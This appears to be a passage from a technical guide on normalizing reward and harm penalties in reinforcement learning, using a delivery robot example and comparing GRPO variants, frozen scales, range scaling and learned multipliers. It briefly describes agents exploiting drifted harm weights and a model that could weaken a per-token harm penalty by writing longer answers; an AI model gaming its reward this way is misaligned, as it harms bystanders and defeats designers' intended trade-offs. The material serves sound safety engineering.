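Bumps increased before s_h did, so drift cannot have caused the initial increase. The robot was trying an unfamiliar route. But s_h then jumped from 0.5 to 4, the effective weight fell from 4 to 0.5, and the robot used the canteen more instead of no longer using it.

The new route through the canteen adds about one delivery for each extra bump. At the intended weight of 2, this lowers the total reward by 1 per extra bump, so training should steer the robot back to its old route. At a weight of 0.5, it raises the total by 0.5, so the updates reinforce the canteen route.

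The scheduled weight stayed at 2, and the auditor confirms that nobody changed the discount factor or the exploration setting. In the replay test, an extra delivery adds 1 to the signal at both checkpoints, while an extra bump subtracts 4 before the change and 0.5 after it. The cause is therefore the harm normalizer. The auditor then tests the robot on the old route alone. If it bumps into more people there too, the lower weight has probably made it less careful in general, since the canteen crowd can't explain those bumps.

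To find out how much of the harm came from drift, the auditor restarts training ten times from the checkpoint before the route opened, five times with s_h frozen at 1, so that the effective weight is 2, and five times with the adaptive scale. If bumps fall back towards 0.2 per shift in the frozen runs but stay near 6 in the adaptive runs, drift kept the robot on the new route. If they stay near 6 in both, the auditor has to look for another cause, perhaps by testing whether the robot can detect people in a crowd.

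The conclusion would be different if the canteen route brought three extra deliveries per bump. The effective weight would still have drifted, but the route would also be worth taking at a weight of 2, since 3 − 2 = 1. Fixing the normalizer would then leave most of the extra bumps, so a designer who found them unacceptable would have to raise w.

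## Choosing a normalization scheme that keeps the intended trade-off

Once the auditor has traced the drift to a normalizer, the designer has to replace it. The best replacement depends on the purpose of the harm weight. If the weight of 2 means that one bump is as bad as two deliveries are good, the replacement must preserve that exchange rate in the original units. If task reward and harm have no common unit, the designer may only want each to keep a steady share of the update. If the building's manager allows one bump every two shifts, the replacement must keep harm within that limit, even if the exchange rate has to change.

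### Combining the terms before one shared scale

The code can keep the exchange rate between reward and harm fixed by computing r − w·h from raw values, before any clipping or normalization, and then dividing the result by one number. In the robot's code, this means moving the subtraction into the environment wrapper, so that every later step receives a single reward.

GRPO computes a separate divisor for each group, which can also reverse a trade-off, even when every group has the right weight. Suppose a school party visits the building one day in ten. A shortcut always lets the robot make one extra delivery, worth 1, but on visiting days the robot also knocks someone over, for a penalty of 20. The robot can't tell the days apart when it chooses a route, but all the attempts in a group take place on the same day. On average, the shortcut changes the return by 0.9·1 − 0.1·19 = −1, so the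 robot should avoid it.

If half of each group takes the shortcut, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the gap between the routes +2 on an ordinary day and −2 on a visiting day. The loss on a visiting day is no longer larger than the gain on an ordinary day, so the average gap becomes 0.9·2 − 0.1·2 = +1.6 and the updates favour the shortcut.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) documents a similar error in models that learn to predict uncertain events. Their log-likelihood reward includes a large penalty for confident wrong predictions, but as with the visiting day, the penalty is rare. GRPO made the models overconfident, while GRPO without the division gave calibrated predictions.

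Dividing by the group's standard deviation also cancels any priority the designer gives to particular start states. Suppose the designer triples r − w·h for shifts that start near a hospital ward, so that mistakes there count more. The standard deviation also triples, so the advantages stay the same. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives this cancellation for multipliers that differ between prompts, and shows that the multipliers still have an effect if the code subtracts the group mean without dividing.

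Using a single divisor for the whole batch avoids both problems. In the school example, the average gap remains −1 divided by a positive number. However, the divisor still changes between updates, which changes how strong the reward is relative to a KL penalty or an entropy bonus.

### Centring without dividing

The code can also subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes this in a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. The paper argues that the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without the division, the update follows the gradient of the average reward, so the harm weight stays at w however often the agent succeeds.

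Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the trade-off between task reward and harm. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that it is the same as subtracting the mean of the other attempts and multiplying by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. For eight attempts, the factor is 7/8 for both task reward and harm, so adjusting the learning rate can offset it.

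Dr. GRPO also removes the division by answer length. This division penalizes each token of a bad 2,000-token answer half as much as each token of an equally bad 1,000-token answer, so a model could weaken the per-token harm penalty by writing more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found this division in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. Dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum answer length, removes the problem.

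The paper's main test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions with a single reward for correct answers. Dr. GRPO preserved reasoning performance and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removed both divisions at once, the test doesn't show the separate effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removed only the division by the standard deviation. This made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards, but it improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers with dense, noisy scores from a reward model. When answers are nearly equal in quality, most of the variation in those scores is noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies it.

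*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) provides the closest measurement of a shifted trade-off. In its setup, a diversity bonus leads the policy to settle on a mixture of two answers. For groups of four, dividing by the standard deviation moved the predicted settling point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695. The size of the shift rose and fell with group size, so a designer would have difficulty correcting for it by adjusting the weight. Unlike this bonus, however, a harm penalty usually doesn't depend on the other answers in the group.

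*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division by the standard deviation because it works as an adaptive step size. This might help by making the gradient depend less on the success rate, p. If one parameter sets the log-odds of success, the gradient of p is p(1 − p), which is 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. The division reduces the difference to a factor of five. Without it, an agent learns slowly from anything that rarely varies, including rare harm. In the *GDPO* experiment without the division, the model never learned the required format.

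A reasonable compromise is to subtract the mean within each group and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps updates at a steady size and keeps the trade-off between reward terms the same across groups. It doesn't amplify groups where only a minor term varies, so learning a small term may still require a larger batch or a longer run.

### Freezing the scales

Freezing a running scale prevents it from causing drift. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, normalized a learned reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the original language model, before reinforcement learning changed it. This was meant to keep the reward's scale consistent, since in some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, did something similar for robot arms,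 estimating a mean and standard deviation for each task before policy learning and then holding them fixed.

Freezing the normalization scales keeps the weight on harm stable, but that weight can still be wrong. With the robot's midway scales of 10 for task reward and 2 for harm, the auditor's control run needed a lower written weight.

The general formula for that weight is

w·s_h/s_r = 2·2/10 = 0.4.

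The signal becomes r/10 − 0.4·h/2 = r/10 − 0.2·h. A delivery now adds 0.1 and a bump subtracts 0.2, so the effective weight is 2.

The same formula works for scales from any stage. With the early scales of 2 and 4, the written weight would be 4 and the signal r/2 − h, so one bump would still cancel two deliveries. An inaccurate estimate of s_h doesn't change this trade-off either, provided the code uses the same number to set the weight and to divide the harm. The choice of reference policy therefore affects only the size of the signal. If the robot causes no harm in the reference sample, s_h is zero, and the designer should use a constant such as 1 instead.

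Subtracting a nonzero mean from individual rewards adds a bonus or penalty to each step, so it should be limited to tasks of fixed length. Freezing the mean stops this bonus or penalty from drifting but doesn't remove it.

### The price when returns double

Suppose the robot later finds a faster way to load parcels and all its task returns double, raising their standard deviation from 10 to 20, while harm stays the same. The table compares three ways of handling this, assuming deliveries and harm vary independently.

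| Scheme | Effective weight before | Effective weight after | Spread of the signal before | Spread of the signal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scales (10, 2), written weight 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 1.08 | 2.04 |
| Separate running scales, written weight 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| One running scale for r − 2·h | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Freezing the normalization scales preserves the weight on harm, but the reward signal nearly doubles. With plain gradient descent, this makes policy updates larger. The critic's targets also grow, and gradient clipping that was rarely triggered before may now affect many batches. Adam offsets much of the increase in update size, as it does for other changes in reward scale.

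The usual remedy is to lower the learning rate. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) states that it should be inversely proportional to the reward scale, so here the designer would halve it. Normalizing rewards removes the need for such adjustments, which is why that paper normalized its learned reward with a running average.

Another remedy is to update the scales only at set points. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) describes a method that alternates between training a reward network and training a policy. It recalculates the reward's mean and standard deviation after the reward network changes and holds them fixed while the policy trains. A designer who does this with separate scales must recalculate the written weight at each update. For example, when the robot's scales reach 20 and 0.5, the written weight must fall to 2·0.5/20 = 0.05.

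In the table, one running scale for the combined reward looks better than frozen scales because it preserves both the weight on harm and the size of the reward signal. Frozen scales are preferable when the objective also includes terms outside the normalized reward. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty with coefficient β from their normalized reward. Because their scale was fixed, β kept a constant meaning, measured in standard deviations of reward on the original model's text. If a running scale doubled during training, the same β would count for twice as much against the reward.

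### Correcting separate scales as they move

Some codebases build separate scales so deeply into their critics or buffers that removing them is impractical. The code can then multiply the normalized harm by s_h/s_r:

r/s_r − w·(s_h/s_r)·(h/s_h) = (r − w·h)/s_r.

The harm scale cancels, and the policy receives the combined reward divided by one number. For the robot, the correcting factor is 2 early in training, 0.2 midway and 0.025 late. Multiplying w = 2 by these factors gives harm coefficients of 4, 0.4 and 0.05. Without the correcting factor, a learned multiplier would have to be adjusted to these values by trial and error.

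The cancellation is exact only if the factor uses the same values that the code divided by. If an injury raises s_h from 2 to 20 after the division but before the code computes the factor, the penalty for that injury is ten times too large. The small constant ε causes a smaller error when it appears in the division but not in the factor.

Clipping between the two steps distorts the trade-off more. Late in training, normalization turns an injury of 100 into 100/0.5 = 200. A clip at 10 reduces this to 10, and the corrected penalty is 2·0.025·10 = 0.5. A delivery adds 1/20 = 0.05, so the injury cancels 10 deliveries instead of 200.

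The factor can also fail when task returns stop varying, because s_r then approaches zero and both terms become very large. The exchange rate is still correct, but the updates may be unusable. Dividing the combined signal by its standard deviation over the batch would fix this without changing the rate.

### Dividing by a known range

A designer who knows the largest possible harm can use it as a fixed divisor. Colaço Carr and colleagues did this in their side-effect penalty by giving a variable that ranges from 0 to k a weight of λ/k, so the penalty for changing it always lies between 0 and λ.

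With range scaling, one value of the penalty strength λ can serve in several settings. The value that worked best in FourRooms, where agents collect tools, was also used in two other gridworlds. In tests of different λ values over 50 seeds in one of those, MudWorld, agents could not complete the task with λ = 0. Performance tended to improve as λ increased, then declined slightly at the highest values. These experiments used small worlds and tables of action values, so they don't show how range scaling works with neural networks.

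Range scaling also sets exchange rates between different kinds of harm, and these may not be the rates the designer wants. Suppose the delivery robot can cause at most 10 bumps and 600 seconds of blocking in a shift. If each kind of harm gets the same λ, 10 bumps count as much as 600 seconds of blocking, so one bump counts as much as 60 seconds. In the designer's original penalty, one bump counted as much as 10 seconds.

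The way the terms are combined also matters. Colaço Carr and colleagues combined the changes with a weighted 2-norm, the square root of a weighted sum of squares. In ForageWorld, where agents should avoid trampling three plants, destroying two plants therefore carries only about 1.41 times the penalty for destroying one, so an agent that has already trampled one plant is penalized less for trampling the next. Adding the scaled changes instead would keep the penalty per plant constant.

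Suppose there is a single harm penalty, h, which ranges from 0 to 10 and is divided by 10, while the task reward has no divisor. For an effective weight of 2, λ must be 20. Overestimating the range doesn't change the effective weight if the designer uses the same estimate to calculate λ. But if the designer picks λ first without accounting for the range, an overestimate makes the effective weight lower than intended.

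### The case for a steady share

Separate normalization is the natural choice when each term should keep its share of the update. The best argument for it is that an agent has to learn about a penalty before it can act on it. Late in the robot's training, the standard deviation of its task returns is 20 and that of harm is 0.5. Suppose two routes bring the same deliveries on average, but one causes an extra bump. At an effective weight of 2, the routes differ by 2 points while the returns on each have a standard deviation of about 20, so the robot would need about 800 shifts on each route before the gap was twice its standard error. Under separate normalization the effective weight is 80, and three shifts on each route would be enough.

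Tuned weights also transfer more easily between settings. A weight of 1 on standardized terms gives task reward and harm equal spread in a building with 20 deliveries per shift and in a warehouse with 2,000, whatever units the designers chose. *GDPO* supports this approach with better results than pooled GRPO in several tasks. Without GDPO's final normalization across the batch, training occasionally failed to converge.

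A scheme can also help a small term without normalizing each term separately. Hu and colleagues compared GDPO with CorrGRPO, which keeps the written weights and changes only the common divisor. After training on coding problems, models of all four sizes solved more of the 228 test problems with CorrGRPO than with GDPO. The smallest solved 9 rather than 8, and the largest 55 rather than 37. Most of the rewards in that test improved together, so the results provide little evidence about terms that conflict.

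If the designer chooses separate normalization, the harm scale needs a lower bound. *Return-based Scaling* divides by the largest of three numbers: the running scale, the noise in the untrained critic's predictions (typically about 0.01), and a scale computed from the current batch. The noise term prevents division by zero before any reward has arrived. The batch term ensures that an unusually large reward enters the statistics before the networks train on it.

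A lower bound of 0.01 on s_h is too low to protect the harm weight, since harm-only normalization with w = 2 could still produce an effective weight of 200. The designer should instead calculate the bound from the highest acceptable weight. If that weight is 4, the bound is 2/4 = 0.5. Under separate normalization, the weight also rises with s_r, so the bound has to be higher. For a task scale of 20 and a maximum weight of 4, it would be 2·20/4 = 10. This is above any value that s_h takes in the robot example, so the bound would determine the weight, and a fixed exchange rate would be simpler. A lower bound also doesn't stop the penalty from weakening when s_h rises.

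### The case for a fixed exchange rate

A fixed rate of exchange between harm and task reward preserves the weight the designer set, which may be based on facts outside the training run. If each bump costs the building's operator £40 in compensation and each delivery earns £20, a weight of 2 on bumps relative to deliveries reflects real losses, which don't change when the robot gets better at its job.

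The two approaches also fail differently. When a fixed rate leaves the harm term small, the agent learns slowly, but more data can fix that. If the rate is wrong, more data brings the agent closer to the best policy for the wrong objective. The 800 shifts in the example are hard to collect on a physical robot but often easy to collect in simulation.

Normalizing each critic separately gives some of the benefit of separate scales without changing the rate at which reward trades against harm, provided the code converts the critics' predictions back to original units before using them. A fixed rate with such critics is therefore the better default when the harm penalty has meaningful units. Normalizing each term separately in the policy's signal suits terms whose written weights never had a clear meaning.

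### Holding harm under a limit

If the requirement is a maximum amount of harm, the designer can use a learned multiplier to set the trade-off between reward and harm. The code must compare the limit with harm measured before clipping or scaling. The policy update can then use either normalization scheme, although Constrained GRPO mostly did better with separate normalization.

The standard update adds a multiple of the excess harm to λ, so its speed depends on the units of the task reward. Ziegler and colleagues used an update without this problem to control how far their model moved from the original one. They had found that runs with the same penalty weight but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances. Applied to harm, their rule is

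e = clip((H − d)/d, −0.2, 0.2)

λ_new = λ·(1 + 0.1·e),

where H is the measured harm and d is the limit. Each update changes λ by at most 2%. Raising it tenfold takes at least 117 updates, whether it starts at 0.1 or at 100, so a change in reward units doesn't alter the controller's speed.

The clip makes the rule slow to respond in an emergency, because harm at ten times the limit raises λ no faster than harm at 1.2 times the limit. The rule also fails if the limit is zero, because it divides by the limit, or if λ starts at zero, because λ would then never grow. Ziegler and colleagues didn't test the rule on harm.

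A limit on harm doesn't fix how many deliveries the agent gives up to avoid each bump. If deliveries become more valuable, λ rises to keep harm at the limit, and avoiding the last bump may mean giving up 50 deliveries. A limit on average harm also permits a few very bad shifts among many good ones, and it counts ten bumps as equal to one fall if h does. Harms that no number of deliveries could justify need their own limits.

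### A decision table

| What must hold | Scheme | Weight to write in the code | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate and steady update size | Combine the terms, then divide by one running or batch-wide scale | w | KL penalty and entropy bonus change in relative strength | A clip on the combined reward, or a separate divisor for each group |
| Exchange rate between all terms, including a KL penalty | Combine and centre without dividing, or freeze the scales | w, or w·s_h/s_r with frozen separate scales | Updates grow with returns, and rare terms are learned slowly | Scales start updating again after a restart |
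| Exchange rate in code that already has separate scales | Multiply normalized harm by s_h/s_r | w | The code must track both scales exactly | A clip or scale update between the division and the correction |
| Comparable penalties across tasks with known bounds | Divide harm by its range, k | λ = w·k | Someone must know the range | Unintended exchange rates between kinds of harm |
| Steady share of the update | Separate normalization with a lower bound on s_h | A weight in standardized units | The exchange rate drifts | Rare harm gets an extreme weight, or frequent harm a weak one |
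| Harm under a limit | Learned multiplier and raw harm counts | None; the designer sets d | The exchange rate is unknown until training ends | Slow response, or a good average that hides severe cases |

After choosing a scheme, the designer should run the replay test before training and again at a later checkpoint, because a library default may add a normalizer that the table doesn't account for.

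### What a training report should disclose

Readers can work out the weight behind a published result only if the report includes:

- the units of the task reward and the harm penalty, and the weight actually used, with one value for each experiment (Colaço Carr and colleagues' paper gives two for the same runs);
- the order in which the code clips, scales, centres and combines the terms, including any division by answer length;
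- the data behind each scale (group, minibatch, batch or whole run), its step size and lower bound, and the policy used to measure it if it is frozen;
- the effective harm weight at the start, middle and end of training, with the final scales beside any learned multiplier;
- the share of harmful steps on which a clip took effect, and how much of the penalty it removed;
- task reward and harm in original units, reported separately for each seed.
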